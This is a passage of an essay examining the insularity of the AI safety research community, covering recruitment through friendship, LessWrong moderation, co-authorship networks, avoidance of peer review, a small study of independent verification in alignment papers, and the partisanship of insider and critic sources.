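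Recruitment can also make a group narrow before anyone writes a paper. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger. According to Tiku, Gabriel Mukobi planned for his Stanford student group to avoid "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because he feared for its reputation. This may have been a sensible way to protect a young group, but those professors were also the people best able to point out its members' mistakes.

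LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a post on the site. Established users' votes also count for more. These rules keep out a lot of poor writing, but they also give people who already have the community's approval more say over which criticism others notice.

Co-authorship is a less anecdotal measure of insularity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers and finds that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write mostly with people from their own field, with only fragile links between the two. Gebru's colleagues may therefore be about as cut off from AI safety researchers as those researchers are from them. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in 2026, describes people with mixed credentials who connect universities with companies.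 They could bring in outside criticism or carry the same assumptions from one institution to another.

Friends in this community do criticise one another, sometimes harshly, as Beckstead and Ó hÉigeartaigh did over FHI. Some members also worry about excessive agreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people in the field, asked about the community's biggest mistakes and told respondents not to defer to other people's opinions. But all these critics already thought the subject important, and people who think it a waste of time are unlikely to write detailed objections.

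One could test whether friendship affects judgement by giving experts inside and outside the community papers with the authors' names removed. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI came fairly close to this, although the reviewers knew whose work it was. Christiano's relatively favourable opinion could have reflected either his ties to MIRI's circle or his long experience with the problems MIRI studied. A better test would need outsiders with time to learn the subject properly.

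### What a university's name covers

CSER's founders openly hoped that Cambridge would make their subject respectable. Critics fear that this respectability has spread to ideas no expert has checked. Edwards noticed that online forums worked like peer review, since authors revised their posts in response to comments. But he told Tiku that specialists never vetted the ideas, and described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

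Krueger makes a related criticism of researchers outside universities. Some told him they avoided the usual machine-learning venues because they were too busy and "nobody wants to". According to Transformer, language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. A competent reviewer could have told them those methods already existed.

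In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University tried to measure how often alignment research is independently checked. He examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. For a sample of *n* papers with no examples, a standard formula gives an upper limit on the true rate of *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), which is 27.8% for ten papers at 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96). Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common.

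The measure is harsher than it looks, because a paper announcing a result can hardly cite someone else's later replication. Navaie was also the only judge and had no comparison group from ordinary machine learning, where Navaie says independent replications are uncommon too. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations in some depth. A larger study with a second judge is under way.

AI-safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. Reviews can also be poor. Overworked academics have handed so many of them to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. These are good reasons to post a paper online before review, as most people in machine learning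 do, but weaker reasons never to submit it.

The criticism fits the university groups less well than the non-profits, since CHAI and FHI published much of their work through ordinary academic channels. But reviewers who accept a paper about Go-playing programs have not judged whether AI threatens humanity. If one of its authors then gives a newspaper a forecast about extinction, readers may assume that Berkeley's experts have tested the forecast too.

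Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A researcher could collect the claims that newspapers and official reports attribute to these groups and sort them by whether they rest on reviewed work, a forum post or someone's opinion. In a simple experiment, the researcher could also show readers the same forecast with and without Oxford's name and ask how much they believe it.

### Who writes the record

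Insiders wrote much of what is known about these groups. Sandberg's history of FHI, LessWrong's account of its own origins and BERI's survey of its users all come from people with reasons to like what they describe. Cambridge's fundraising pages are no more neutral. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also supports Asterisk, which published Tom Ough's article on FHI's decline and Brennan's attack on the TESCREAL label. Ough and Transformer disclose this funding. Even so, Transformer printed Hendrycks's complaint about grant-makers, which suggests its editors have some freedom, though a single article can't show how much.

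The critics aren't neutral either. Torres belonged to the movement for ten years before turning against it, and fellow contributors reviewed Ahmed's study. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and she worries that some bring the AI-safety community's assumptions with them. She estimates that about a fifth of those on Time's recent lists of influential people in AI come from the AI-safety field. She gives no example of an article that such a journalist got wrong, so her account shows access to the press but not yet distorted coverage.

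The most reliable testimony comes from people who spoke against their own side, such as Ó hÉigeartaigh on FHI's management or Edwards on AI takeover. One side or the other wrote most of the documents for the public. Rejected grant applications, letters between grant-makers and professors, and Oxford's files on FHI would be more useful than another interview.
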